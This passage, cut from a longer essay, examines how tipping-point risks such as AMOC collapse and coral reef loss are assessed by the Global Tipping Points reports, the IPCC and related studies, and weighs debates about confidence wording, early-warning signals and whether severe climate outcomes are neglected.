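| –, – –, – – – | Evidence that the system lacks such a feedback, with low, medium or high confidence |

The Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets each have three plus signs, and the AMOC has two. The Amazon has three for local dieback, two for regional dieback and one for continental dieback, a useful distinction that is lost when people refer to a single "Amazon tipping point". El Niño has two minus signs.

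A rating concerns only whether a system *can* tip under plausible conditions in the coming centuries to millennia. Predicting whether it will tip also requires knowing the threshold, whether warming will pass it, and for how long. Readers could easily mistake three plus signs beside Greenland for a high probability of collapse, just as readers of the IPCC confuse confidence with likelihood.

Since 2023, Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* has added river deltas, peat bogs and the East Asian summer monsoon. It also raised the top of its range for Greenland, now 0.8–3.4°C, after a new study found near-complete melting at 3.2–3.4°C of warming, which suggested a more resilient ice sheet. Its page of key messages still puts Greenland's likely threshold at around 1.5°C. For the AMOC, it gives about 2°C, half the 2022 central estimate, although the chapter calls the likelihood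 of a collapse on the current trajectory uncertain.

Some ratings have changed direction. In 2022 Armstrong McKay and colleagues classed Arctic winter sea ice as a core tipping element with medium confidence. The 2023 report rated it as not a tipping system, and the 2025 report moved it to "uncertain". Barents Sea ice, one of the six tipping points that were expected to become likely below 2°C, now has a minus sign. Researchers who follow the evidence should revise their ratings, but these revisions suggest that a medium-confidence rating may change within three years. They also suggest that a count such as "six tipping points" is a poor headline, because it gives the Barents Sea the same weight as Greenland.

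### Whether coral reefs have passed their threshold

The best-known finding of 2025 is that warm-water coral reefs are already crossing their tipping point. CICERO, a Norwegian institute that contributed to the report behind this finding, announced it under the headline *New report confirms world reaches first climate tipping point* (2025).

Global warming has reached about 1.4°C, above the central estimate of 1.2°C for the coral reefs' threshold. Between 2023 and 2025, reefs went through the worst bleaching on record, with signs of die-off in many regions. From this evidence, the report concludes that extensive reefs will disappear unless warming falls back, eventually towards 1°C.

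The first part depends on which central estimate one uses. The 2022 estimate was 1.5°C, which would mean the reefs had not yet crossed their threshold. The 2025 chapter does not list the coral threshold among its updates, so the lower estimate of 1.2°C presumably dates from the 2023 report. With a straight-line distribution like the one for Greenland, the 2022 estimates give a 32% chance that reefs have passed their threshold at 1.4°C. Moving the peak to 1.2°C, a change well within the uncertainty, raises that chance to 55% if the end points stay the same.

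The bleaching is strong, direct evidence of harm, but weaker evidence of a tipping point, because it coincided with an El Niño, which temporarily adds to ocean heat. If reefs have passed a tipping point, they will keep declining or fail to recover even when the water cools for a few years. Researchers will need to observe reefs through those cooler years to find out.

A sceptic could also point to adaptation. The 2022 paper says corals may be able to adapt if warming slows. The 2025 report recommends reducing overfishing and nutrient pollution to make reefs more resilient. If that works, the threshold varies between reefs and people can partly shift it. The outlook is still poor, since even the IPCC's earlier projection was that at most 30% of reefs would survive 1.5°C. The dispute is about whether a single threshold describes the decline and whether the world has passed it. The evidence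 for either claim is much weaker than the evidence for rapid, widespread loss.

The claim also became firmer as others repeated it. The chapter says that warming has crossed the *central estimate*. The Potsdam Institute's *New UN brief highlights governance challenge of Earth system tipping points* (2026) says that warming has likely exceeded the estimated *range*, which would leave hardly any doubt that the threshold has been crossed. In the 2022 figures, the top of that range is 2°C.

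### A different process from the IPCC's

The Exeter reports borrow the IPCC's confidence scale, and like the IPCC they synthesise published research, but the two bodies work very differently.

| | IPCC | *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Working-group leaders choose them, largely from nominees of governments and observer organisations | A university-led project with 20 editors, several of them at Exeter |
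| Review | Outside experts, then experts and governments | Named reviewers, including some of the report's editors |
| Approval | Governments agree on the summary line by line | None by governments |
| Money | Mainly from governments | Sponsors and partners include the Bezos Earth Fund, the Quadrature Climate Foundation and WWF |
| Policy | Neutral | Recommends specific goals and actions |

The chapter with the ratings had 38 authors and 17 reviewers. One reviewer, Lenton, led the whole report, and another led its section of case studies. Most of the others were outsiders, so this was a real review, but the IPCC's procedure makes it harder for one group's view to pass unchallenged. Lenton also helped to write the 2008 and 2022 papers, and several of his 2022 co-authors worked on the 2025 chapter, so agreement between these publications is weak evidence that they are right.

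The report did not need government approval, so governments could not delete alarming sentences for political reasons. The team also produced two editions in two years, much faster than the IPCC works. However, governments have not committed themselves to the report's findings. According to a disclaimer, the views are the authors' own and not those of their employers or funders.

The policy advice in the Global Tipping Points reports makes their science harder for some readers to trust. Global Tipping Points' *Key Recommendations* (2023) calls for an "emergency footing" and an end to fossil-fuel emissions before 2050. The second edition, Global Tipping Points (2025), came out in October, a month before the COP30 climate talks in Brazil, with a foreword by the diplomat who was to preside over them. It asks governments to halve greenhouse-gas emissions by 2030 compared with 2010, and gives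 advocacy groups a critical role in "mobilising political will". Much of it concerns "positive tipping points", such as falling prices that make solar power spread faster.

The ratings give critics of these policies only limited grounds to suspect that the authors chose their thresholds to support them. An author who wanted to frighten people would hardly have removed the summer sea ice, kept El Niño off the list and raised the top of Greenland's range. The key messages are more open to this suspicion, and the chapter is a better source for the evidence. The key messages describe the AMOC as at risk of collapse below 2°C but omit the chapter's remark that nobody knows how likely this is.

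### The United Nations brief of 2026

In June 2026 the Scientific Advisory Board of the UN Secretary-General published a brief on tipping points, produced with the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. According to the SSRC, an American social-science organisation, the board's members choose the subjects of such briefs on the Secretary-General's advice and consult outside experts.

The official summary, United Nations University's *Earth system tipping points*, is more guarded than the Exeter report. It says that certainty varies about which systems are close to a threshold and how soon large changes could follow, and that several systems are at increasing risk of reaching tipping points "or have already begun crossing" them. It lists coral reefs among these systems, with the ice sheets, the Amazon and ocean circulation, but gives no separate verdict on reefs. Its advice is mostly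 about method, urging leaders to combine many kinds of scientific information and to make decisions even when uncertainty is high. That advice suits thresholds with ranges as wide as these.

The brief brings the subject to governments that may not read a 300-page report, but it adds little independent evidence. Its suggested reading includes the 2022 paper and the Exeter project's website, and Potsdam Institute researchers worked on both the paper and the project. The paper, the two reports and the brief come largely from the same group of scientists, so they do not amount to four separate warnings.

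## The dispute over how the IPCC treats tipping points

Some climate scientists think the IPCC understates the danger of tipping points, while others think the term itself misleads people. A collapse of the AMOC is a good test case because the IPCC made a specific statement about it in AR6, oceanographers have published much evidence since then, and a collapse would harm several continents.

### What AR6 left open

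According to Allan and colleagues, the AMOC is very likely to weaken this century under every emissions scenario, although they have low confidence in how much. They also write in statement C.3.4 of their summary, "There is medium confidence that there will not be an abrupt collapse before 2100." They think a collapse would very likely shift the tropical rain belt south, weaken the African and Asian monsoons and make Europe drier.

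AR6's statement about collapse gives a confidence level but no probability. It omits the likelihood term used in the IPCC's 2019 special report on the ocean, which called a collapse this century "very unlikely", also with medium confidence. Readers could infer very different probabilities from the AR6 statement.

| Reading of C.3.4 | Chance of a collapse before 2100 |
|---|---|
| By the IPCC's current rules | Not stated |
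| As if "very unlikely" still applied | 0–10% |
| As "unlikely" | 0–33% |
| By the numbers the IPCC attached to "medium confidence" for its 2001 report | 33–67% |

Even a specialist paper, *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023), summarises the IPCC's assessments as suggesting that a full collapse is "unlikely" this century. C.3.4 does not contain that likelihood term.

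C.3.4 also covers only a collapse before 2100. If the circulation passed a point of no return in 2060 but did not stop until 2140, the statement would still be correct. But a government deciding on emissions needs to know about the point of no return, because emission cuts after it could no longer prevent the collapse.

### Warning signs in the temperature record

The AMOC carries warm, salty water north. In the far North Atlantic the water cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and flows back south at depth. Rain and meltwater dilute the surface water and make it lighter, so less of it sinks. The weaker current then brings less salt north, which dilutes the water further. Beyond some threshold, this feedback might sustain itself.

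Continuous measurements of the current began only in 2004. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen therefore used sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland, which go back to 1870, as a substitute. They looked for "critical slowing down", the tendency of a system near a tipping point to recover more slowly from disturbances. In a simple model, each year's departure from normal, x, is a fixed share a of the previous year's, plus random noise:

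xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + noise

The variance of x, which measures how widely it fluctuates, is then the variance of the noise divided by 1 − a².

| Share of a disturbance left after one year (a) | Left after five years | Variance, if the noise has a variance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 1.3 |
| 80% | 33% | 2.8 |
| 95% | 77% | 10.3 |

As a system loses stability, successive years become more alike and the fluctuations grow. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found both signs in the temperature record, estimated how fast the Atlantic overturning circulation was losing stability, and extrapolated to the point where it would have none. They put the collapse around mid-century, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095.

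That range depends on the assumptions that the AMOC is approaching a threshold of this kind, that the stress on it keeps growing steadily, and that temperatures south of Greenland track the current. If any of these is wrong, the date has little meaning, so the range does not mean a 95% chance of collapse by 2095.

*Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, a preprint by MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026), reports the views of 61 experts from 11 countries who met in June 2026 to discuss the AMOC. They broadly agreed that statistical warning signs are not yet fit for use on the real ocean, partly because they can give false alarms. They disagreed about whether temperatures south of Greenland are a reliable measure of the current, since winds, clouds and air pollution also affect them.

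They also could not agree on whether the AMOC has weakened since about 1850. Ta Nea's *Κατάρρευση-σοκ* (2026) describes studies with conflicting results. One reconstruction shows a decline since 1940 that has more than doubled in rate since 2004, while a study from January 2025 found no significant decline in 60 years.

### Collapses in computer models

Another way to look for warning signs is to simulate an AMOC collapse and study what precedes it. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) produced the first such collapse in the Community Earth System Model, a widely used climate model. When they tested the usual statistical warning signs on the simulation, the results depended on which years before the collapse they analysed.

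"Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course" (2024) proposed a physical warning sign for the collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), as an alternative to statistical ones. The sign is based on the amount of fresh water that the AMOC carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic. If the current removes fresh water from the Atlantic, any weakening leaves more of it behind, which weakens the current further. In the paper's model simulation, this transport reached a minimum before the AMOC collapsed. Reconstructions that combine observations with models suggest that the real AMOC is moving towards tipping, but this sign can't be used to predict when it would tip.

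van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, found a more visible sign in a detailed ocean simulation. As the AMOC weakened, the Gulf Stream drifted north near Cape Hatteras on the American east coast, then jumped 219 km within two years. The AMOC collapsed a few decades later. Satellites show that the real Gulf Stream has also drifted north there since 1993. This is indirect evidence that the AMOC is weakening, but the Gulf Stream can presumably drift for other reasons, and the more alarming sign in the simulation was the jump.

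Both collapses came from adding fresh water to the Atlantic. MacGilchrist and colleagues caution that such experiments often add it in unrealistic places, and in amounts that are unrealistic given how fast Greenland can melt. They think a warmer atmosphere, which prevents the ocean from losing heat, may be a more likely cause of change. They therefore want modellers to look for tipping points by raising carbon dioxide instead.

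*Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker et al., 2025) tested 34 climate models with extreme increases in greenhouse gases or fresh water. The AMOC weakened in all of them but never stopped completely. Winds over the Southern Ocean keep drawing deep water to the surface, and an equal amount has to sink elsewhere. The AMOC could stop only if enough water sank in the Pacific. Some sinking began there in almost all the models, but it was too weak. The researchers concluded that a collapse this century is unlikely.

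This is the best evidence in favour of AR6's judgement, but it has two limits. First, the models share known faults. Hansen and colleagues note that current Earth system models do not represent how ice sheets interact with ocean circulation, and that they poorly resolve some ocean processes that matter to the AMOC. Second, the result depends on how collapse is defined. A current that had lost most of its strength but still flowed would not have collapsed by Baker's standard, though northern Europe might feel much of the same cooling.

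### The estimates of 2026

In April 2026 Valentin Portmann of the French institute Inria and his colleagues tried to narrow the disagreement between models over how much the AMOC will slow. Antena 3's *Descoperire îngrijorătoare* reports that some models show no slowdown by 2100 and others a slowdown of 65%. Portmann's team compared four statistical methods for combining the models with observations of the ocean. The best was ridge regression, which can use many overlapping measurements without giving any of them too much weight. Using this method, the team estimated that the AMOC will weaken by 43–59% by 2100, about 60% more than earlier models had suggested, according to Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'*.

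Losing half of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) would be serious, but it would not be a collapse. The team wrote that the AMOC is closer to a tipping point than many models suggest, but that claim is hard to interpret because nobody knows where the tipping point is. Laura Jackson, who studies the AMOC at the UK's Met Office, told Live Science that it is still an open question which model projections are most likely.

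A study in July 2026 estimated the chance that a collapse is already unavoidable. tportal's *Zbogom blagoj europskoj klimi*, citing New Scientist, reports that researchers ran 21 simulations with different emissions and rates of melting in Greenland. The chance was 10% if emissions had peaked in 2025, and 23% in a scenario with more realistic melting. It rose to 80% if the world did not reach net zero emissions until 2100. On average, 84 years passed between the point of no return and the collapse.

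Those results are compatible with C.3.4. If the circulation passed the point of no return in 2026 and took the average 84 years to collapse, it would do so in 2110, ten years after the period that AR6 covers. The percentages are rough, though, because they come from only 21 simulations with one model. Jonathan Baker, who led the 2025 study, called the work valuable but said that researchers need to compare more models.

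The AMOC may have no fixed temperature at which it collapses, and how fast the Earth warms could determine whether it does, according to a Utrecht University release in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026). If so, a single threshold such as 2°C would be a poor guide to when the AMOC might tip.

### The case for acting before certainty

Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer at the Potsdam Institute who has studied the AMOC for 35 years, thinks the world must do whatever it takes to avoid a collapse. Ta Nea's *Κλιματικός συναγερμός* (2026) quotes him saying that even a 5% chance was too high, and that the chance now seems to exceed 50%. The 50% figure is his own judgement, since Portmann's study estimates how much the current will weaken and does not give a probability of collapse.

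His argument for action does not need the higher figure. A precaution is worth its cost if

(reduction in the probability of collapse) × (damage from a collapse) > cost of the precaution

If a collapse would do 200 times as much damage as the precaution costs, cutting the probability of collapse by half a percentage point is enough to justify the precaution. Estimates of the damage are large. Live Science reports that a collapse would more than halve the land suitable for growing wheat and maize and last for centuries or longer.

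The formula also shows that cutting emissions can prevent a collapse only before the point of no return. In the July 2026 model, the chance of an unavoidable collapse was 70 percentage points lower if emissions had peaked in 2025 than if the world reached net zero only in 2100. In the cases where collapse was unavoidable, only preparation would help.

In October 2024, 44 climate scientists, including Rahmstorf, wrote an open letter to the Nordic Council of Ministers, through which the Nordic governments cooperate. They warned that the risk of a major change in the AMOC had been greatly underestimated, and urged the ministers to assess the risk and do more to reduce it. Aleksi Nummelin and other researchers went into more detail in a 2026 report. According to Kansan Uutiset's *Atlantin merivirrat heikkenevät oletettua voimakkaammin*, they want the Nordic countries to lead a monitoring and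 warning system, account for an AMOC collapse in their plans for securing essential supplies, and tighten emission targets as the risk grows.

These proposals do not require anyone to settle the probability first. Monitoring is cheap compared with the possible damage, and there are plenty of other compelling reasons to cut emissions, as Nummelin himself pointed out in 2024.

Critics of the IPCC's caution have a better case against the wording of C.3.4 than against the judgement behind it. The statement gives no probability and does not cover a collapse that becomes unavoidable before 2100 but happens later. But the experts who met in June 2026 still disagreed about whether realistic warming could make the AMOC tip at all. If the IPCC had adopted Rahmstorf's 50%, it would have claimed an agreement that does not exist. It could instead have written that specialists disagree about whether a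 collapse is possible, and that nobody can yet rule out a substantial chance that one will become unavoidable this century.

### The case against the tipping-point framing

Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) make the opposite criticism in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*. They want governments to act quickly but doubt that talking about tipping points helps. They argue that the term lumps together very different processes in nature and society and conveys urgency without giving people a useful basis for action.

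One objection is that people confuse temperature goals with physical thresholds. Governments chose 1.5°C as a policy goal, and the climate does not suddenly change when warming passes it. Anyone who believes it does may conclude at 1.6°C that further effort is pointless, although every additional tenth of a degree does harm.

They also argue that tipping points are too uncertain and abstract to work as goals for governments. For example, the 2022 reassessment gives a range of 1.4°C to 8°C for the AMOC's threshold. If governments knew the threshold was 2°C, they could organise their efforts around staying below it. With such a wide range, no government can tell whether its own cuts would make the difference.

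Participants at the Paris workshop of November 2025 agreed that the IPCC's definition was a problem. AR6 defines a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, "often abruptly and/or irreversibly". Because of the word "often", the definition also covers slow, reversible changes. Hansen and colleagues record complaints that the definition was vague and that natural and social scientists used the term in conflicting ways.

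The workshop proposed instead to define a tipping system as a part of the Earth system that, past a critical threshold, undergoes self-reinforcing changes that are abrupt, "not reversible on human timescales", or both. A self-reinforcing collapse of the AMOC that lasted for centuries would qualify, but a steady weakening that stopped when warming stopped would not. The participants acknowledged that "human timescales" still needs a definition and that some systems have several thresholds.

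A more precise definition would answer only part of the criticism. Kopp and colleagues also make a claim about how people respond to the framing, and the evidence for that has to come from studies of people. Those who favour the term can reply that it has drawn attention to dangers that average projections hide. Stocker, Belcher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Insights from Climate Tipping Point Science* that exaggerating tipping points and playing them down can each paralyse the response and damage trust in science.

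The two camps are closer than they seem. C.3.4 does not use the term "tipping point". It names one current, one kind of change and one date, which is the sort of specific language Kopp and colleagues recommend. Adding a probability, or an explanation of why the IPCC cannot give one, would address much of Rahmstorf's concern without reintroducing the term.

### Proposals for a formal assessment

In *Reflecting on the science of climate tipping points*, Stocker, Jones and colleagues (2025) proposed that the IPCC reconcile the diverging views through a formal assessment within the next decade, conducted together with IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity. They argued that the IPCC had already built robust agreement on other complex questions, such as climate sensitivity and how far humans have caused climate change. Their group included Timothy Lenton, who leads the Global Tipping Points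 reports, and Gabriele Hegerl, a climate scientist at the University of Edinburgh.

Several countries had also asked the IPCC for a special report on tipping points during the AR7 cycle. After long negotiations, governments settled for a chapter in the physical-science report. A special report would have had its own Summary for Policymakers, but the chapter will have to share the limited space in one summary with nine other chapters.

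### AR7's first chapter on the subject

Chapter 8 of the Working Group I report will be the IPCC's first dedicated chapter on abrupt changes, critical thresholds and tipping points, which AR6 covered across many chapters. Stocker, Belcher and colleagues say the new chapter should bring together what scientists know, what they don't know and what they can say about likelihoods. Working Group II, which assesses impacts, has no matching chapter, so readers may still have to search for how a collapse would affect harvests or health.

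The Paris workshop brought together 73 scientists, including most of the chapter's authors, to prepare for this work. The organisers wanted the three working groups to start from the same concepts, and did not ask the participants to assess the evidence. The participants produced more than 80 recommendations.

Many of the recommendations concern the consequences of tipping. Hansen and colleagues recommend that AR7's authors compare a world in which the AMOC collapses with one in which it does not, and add the results to the IPCC's online atlas of regional projections. The working groups would write joint storylines that follow a collapse from the ocean to farms and cities. They would also redraw the coloured diagrams of rising risk to show it with and without tipping events. For Working Group III, participants suggested testing whether hydropower, bioenergy and forests planted to store carbon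 would still work after such an event.

These additions would be especially useful outside Europe. Stocker, Belcher and colleagues point out that researchers studying an AMOC collapse have concentrated more on cooling around the North Atlantic than on the southward shift of tropical rain, partly because most of them work in rich northern countries. An official in West Africa could use a regional storyline to plan for a failed monsoon, even if the storyline came without a probability.

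The workshop did less to settle the dispute about likelihood. The draft proceedings attached to the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026) include among their "big unanswered questions" how scientists should respond when people ask when such events might happen and how likely they are. Participants recommended examining individual model runs and setting up a common way to estimate uncertainty, and the results could inform Chapter 8.

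The chapter is at an early stage. Its writing team submitted a preliminary draft, or zero-order draft, in February 2026 for informal comments from other authors and invited experts. The team planned to meet again in Chile in April. The formal reviews by experts and governments and the line-by-line approval of the summary come later.

### The World Climate Research Programme's review

The WCRP has been preparing its own assessment to support AR7, with Hegerl leading a team of more than 75 authors. According to *High Impact events and tipping dynamics*, by Hegerl, Liddy and colleagues, the team plans to submit the assessment to a scientific journal as a single review paper and hopes to build agreement on how well researchers understand the subject. They ask which outcomes would be worst, whether models represent the processes reliably, and what past climates and present observations can add.

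It is behind schedule. At the Paris workshop, its authors expected to finish around the middle of 2026, but in July Stocker, Belcher and colleagues expected it to appear late in the year.

In their draft slides, Hegerl and colleagues report high confidence that the AMOC will weaken and medium confidence that "it will not collapse beyond 21st century". The wording is unclear, and the final version will have to specify whether they mean a collapse before or after 2100. If they mean before, their judgement is the same as AR6's despite five years of new studies. If they mean after, it is considerably more reassuring than AR6's, and they would need strong evidence for it.

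The WCRP's list of traits for recognising a tipping system draws on the work of Kopp and colleagues. One trait, a long delay between the point of no return and the full effect, fits the AMOC well and would help authors avoid the gap in C.3.4. The WCRP team does not aim to estimate the temperature at which each system would tip, whereas the Exeter reports do.

Agreement between the WCRP review and AR7 will be weak evidence that either is right, because many of the same people are writing both. Hegerl and Ricarda Winkelmann, who helps lead the review's section on ice, are both lead authors for Working Group I. Participants in Paris stressed that the IPCC would still have to make its own assessment.

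WCRP researchers were also considering an expert elicitation, to avoid overconfidence and show how uncertain the thresholds are. For the AMOC, the organisers could ask each specialist to estimate the chance of a collapse before 2100 and, separately, the chance that a later collapse becomes unavoidable before then. Unless the questions defined "collapse", Baker and Rahmstorf might give different answers even if they agreed about what the ocean will do.

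## Measuring how much attention the worst outcomes receive

Checking how the IPCC worded its one statement about an AMOC collapse is easier than judging whether an assessment of several thousand pages neglects severe outcomes in general. Some researchers have tried to judge this by counting how often each level of warming appears in the text.

### Counting temperatures

In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) counted every temperature written in the form "X°C" in AR5's working-group reports and the special reports published up to 2020. They then compared each temperature's share of the mentions with its probability, which they took from a 2015 book by Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman that estimated how much warming would eventually follow from a given concentration of carbon dioxide. Jehn and colleagues concentrated on 700 parts per million (ppm), which many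 climate research scenarios exceed by 2100, and on 550 ppm, which they expected if governments carried out their stated policies.

At 700 ppm, warming of 3°C or more has a probability of about two-thirds but accounted for just over 10% of temperature mentions. Warming of 6°C or more has a probability of 10% but accounted for less than 1% of mentions. More than half of all mentions were of 1.5°C.

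Many of the matches at high temperatures were not about global warming. In AR5's report on impacts, "8°C" appears only three times, once for local warming in the Arctic and once for the temperature that suits salmon best. Excluding such matches would make the measured coverage of extreme warming even lower.

The choice of concentration matters more. Mentions and probabilities roughly match at 450 ppm, or at 550 ppm if the count excludes the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C. Someone who excluded that report and expected governments to keep to their stated policies would therefore find much less neglect. The probabilities also refer to eventual warming, which can take centuries, while much of the IPCC's text is about this century.

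On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic of *Betting on the best case* objected that newer estimates of climate sensitivity have a narrower range. The narrower range hardly changes the result at 700 ppm, making 6°C of warming slightly less likely and 3°C more likely. That concentration is about 1.3 doublings above the pre-industrial 280 ppm, so 3°C of warming requires a sensitivity of only 2.3°C, and 6°C requires 4.5°C. On the lognormal curve used earlier for climate sensitivity, the chances of reaching 3°C and 6°C are about 82% and 9%.

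Jehn and colleagues also searched two databases of research papers, Web of Science and Google Scholar, and found a similar pattern, but the searches returned too many false matches to give firm numbers. If the pattern is real, much of the neglect began with a lack of studies for panels to summarise.

### The shift since AR5

*Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) extended the count to all the IPCC's reports up to April 2022, which contain about 11,000 temperature mentions. The first four assessments gave roughly equal attention to temperatures above and below 2°C. In AR6, only 14% of mentions were above 2°C, and 49% were of 1.5°C. Without the special report on 1.5°C, the 1.5°C share would fall only to 45%.

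To estimate the errors, Jehn and colleagues read a random sample of 60 mentions of each temperature. For temperatures up to 4°C, about 70–90% of the mentions referred to a change in global temperature, but for higher temperatures only 10–40% did.

They think the main cause was the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which governments set goals of 1.5°C and well below 2°C. The agreement can't explain how the shift began, because AR5 came out before it and already concentrated on 2°C. But governments had formally adopted a 2°C goal in 2010, so the shift could still have happened because the IPCC followed the goals governments had set.

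### A count that points the other way

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, counted mentions of emissions scenarios instead of temperatures. The very-high-emissions scenarios, RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, account for about half of the mentions in the AR5 and AR6 impacts reports. By this measure, the IPCC gives extreme warming too much attention.

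Both counts can be accurate. A simulation with very high emissions passes 1.5°C and 2°C on its way to 4°C, so researchers can also use it to study mild warming. A graph labelled "RCP8.5" may show the effects of more than 4°C without printing that number, so it is left out of the temperature count. A sentence about losses "above 2°C" counts as a mention of 2°C even though it is about greater warming.

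A third approach is to compare a summary with the longer text behind it. Galiani and co-authors used language models to do this in a 2026 study, quoted in an opinion column in The Spectator Australia. They found that the IPCC's summaries lean towards the more severe figures in the technical summaries, though they stay within the accepted ranges. A summary that leans this way could still omit outcomes outside those ranges.

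### "Climate Endgame"

Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, worked on both temperature counts and cited them in *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the best-known call for more research on the worst cases. It argues that scientists have dangerously neglected the question of whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. It also cites a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 9% of which had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict. The review is better evidence of neglect than the temperature counts because it examined what the papers discuss.

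Kemp and colleagues propose a four-part agenda. They define extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more by 2100. They define global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing a quarter of the world's population, with severe disruption to systems such as food supply, within years or decades. They admit the population threshold is partly arbitrary.

| Subject | Examples of the proposed work |
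|---|---|
| Extreme states of the Earth system | Find out which changes would be irreversible and whether one could trigger another |
| Mass illness and death | Study famine, extreme weather, conflict and insect-borne disease at higher temperatures and over longer periods |
| Fragile societies | Trace how damage could spread through conflict, financial crises and people's own responses |
| Integrated catastrophe assessments | Combine the results with other global dangers, and test models of food and trade networks against standard catastrophic scenarios |

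"Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper, called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change. None of the IPCC's 14 earlier special reports had covered the subject, and the paper said a new one could stimulate research, as the report on 1.5°C had done.

### Objections and replies

Burgess and colleagues agree that scientists should study catastrophes, but they consider the emissions assumed in much of this work implausible. *Climate Endgame* maps future heat using SSP3-7.0, a scenario with heavy coal use and no climate policy. Burgess and colleagues consider SSP2-4.5 a more plausible high-end scenario. The IPCC's very likely range for warming under that scenario is 2.1–3.5°C by 2100, and Burgess and colleagues cite projected losses of about 2–15% of world output for such warming. *Climate Endgame* also seems to overstate the chance of high climate sensitivity. It attributes to the IPCC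 an 18% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C, which is hard to reconcile with AR6's ranges. Those leave at most a 17% chance above 4°C if the probability outside them is split equally between the high and low ends.

In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues answer that a strong climate response or longer-lasting emissions could produce the same temperatures with lower yearly emissions. They also distinguish high warming from catastrophe. A fragile society might collapse after moderate warming, and a count of high-emissions scenarios doesn't measure how well researchers have studied that possibility.

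They support this with a calculation. Disaster could arise in emissions, the climate's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies or the way people react. If each of these five layers has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the layers are independent, the overall chance of catastrophe is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

The 99% for each layer is an assumption. At 99.9%, the chance that at least one layer fails is 0.5%. Kemp and colleagues note that the layers are not really independent. Dependence can't raise the total above 5%, the sum of five separate 1% chances, and it would lower the total to 1% if the same events caused every failure. The calculation also assumes that failure in any one layer is enough for a catastrophe, which seems doubtful for high emissions alone.

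Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, accept the need for research on the worst cases but think that focusing on them could make climate change seem unsolvable and discourage people from acting. In *Reply to Bhowmik et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues point out that studies comparing hopeful and fearful messages have mixed results, and that an article their critics cite found worry to be the best single predictor of support for climate action. But people who already support action may simply worry more, so that finding doesn't show how a report on societal collapse would affect its readers. The evidence that such work makes people fatalistic is no stronger, so the risk of fatalism is a poor reason to avoid the research.

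Researchers also disagree about where effort would do the most good. Bhowmik and colleagues would rather help communities of roughly 10,000 to a million people plan and share solutions than produce another IPCC report. Burgess and colleagues fear that more work on catastrophe would crowd out research on likelier futures. Kemp and colleagues call the community work a useful complement. It is in principle, but researchers' time is limited, and none of these authors estimates what an extra year of either kind of work would achieve.

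The IPCC may also be the wrong body for the job. Kemp, Xu and colleagues concede, in a reply to the legal scholars Ruhl and Craig, that it is slow and that its consensus procedure tends towards the lowest common denominator. They still prefer it because few other bodies have comparable legitimacy and experience.

### What the IPCC did

Governments have not commissioned the report that Kemp and colleagues wanted. Switzerland was already promoting a special report on tipping points in May 2022, when Geneva Environment Network (2022) held a briefing on it. Three months later, *Climate Endgame* proposed broadening that idea. At the IPCC's meeting in Istanbul in January 2024, tipping points were among four groups of proposals for special reports (Third World Network, 2024). The agreed work plan includes only one special report, on cities, which governments had already promised (Earth Negotiations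 Bulletin, *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024*, 2024).

Governments settled instead for Chapter 8 of AR7's physical-science report. A draft outline called it "Abrupt changes, tipping points and high impact events in the Earth system" (IPCC, 2025). The title governments approved adds "low-likelihood" and mentions tipping points only as one kind of critical threshold (IPCC, 2025). According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements*, governments also put off deciding on an expert meeting about the subject, although the Paris workshop went ahead later that year.

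The chapter corresponds to the first part of the *Climate Endgame* agenda. According to the IPCC's *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group I Contribution* (2026), it will cover physical changes and their climatic consequences. The outlines do not mention mass death or societal collapse. The Swiss initiative came before *Climate Endgame*, so the chapter is only weak evidence that the paper changed anyone's mind.

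### How far to trust the counts

Word counts don't measure quality. One paragraph that explains how an ice sheet could collapse, and what to watch for, is more useful than fifty passing mentions of 5°C. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge this and call their first study a starting point for discussion.

Assessments often mention 1.5°C as a goal. Governments asked what it would take to meet that goal and what they would gain, and answering them requires repeating the number many times, which doesn't imply that such low warming is likely. One commenter on the 2022 study suggested checking how many mentions appear near phrases such as "Paris Agreement" or "policy targets". This would be easy to check, and if a large share do, the claim that the worst outcomes are neglected would be considerably weaker.

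Lower expected emissions, which have since led modellers to lower their highest scenario, justify some of the move away from temperatures above 4°C, but not the lack of attention to the range just above 2°C. When the 2022 study appeared, median estimates of warming under existing policies were 2.5–2.9°C, yet only 14% of the temperature mentions in AR6 were above 2°C. In the discussion of the study, its author placed the research gap mainly between 2°C and 3.5°C, where the evidence for it is strongest. Warming in that range is roughly what the world should expect, so the counts are better evidence that the IPCC underplayed likely outcomes than that it neglected unlikely, severe ones.

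### An audit for any assessment

Reading what an assessment says about one outcome is more informative than counting numbers. An auditor could choose a severe outcome, find every passage about it, and ask the following questions.

| Question | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
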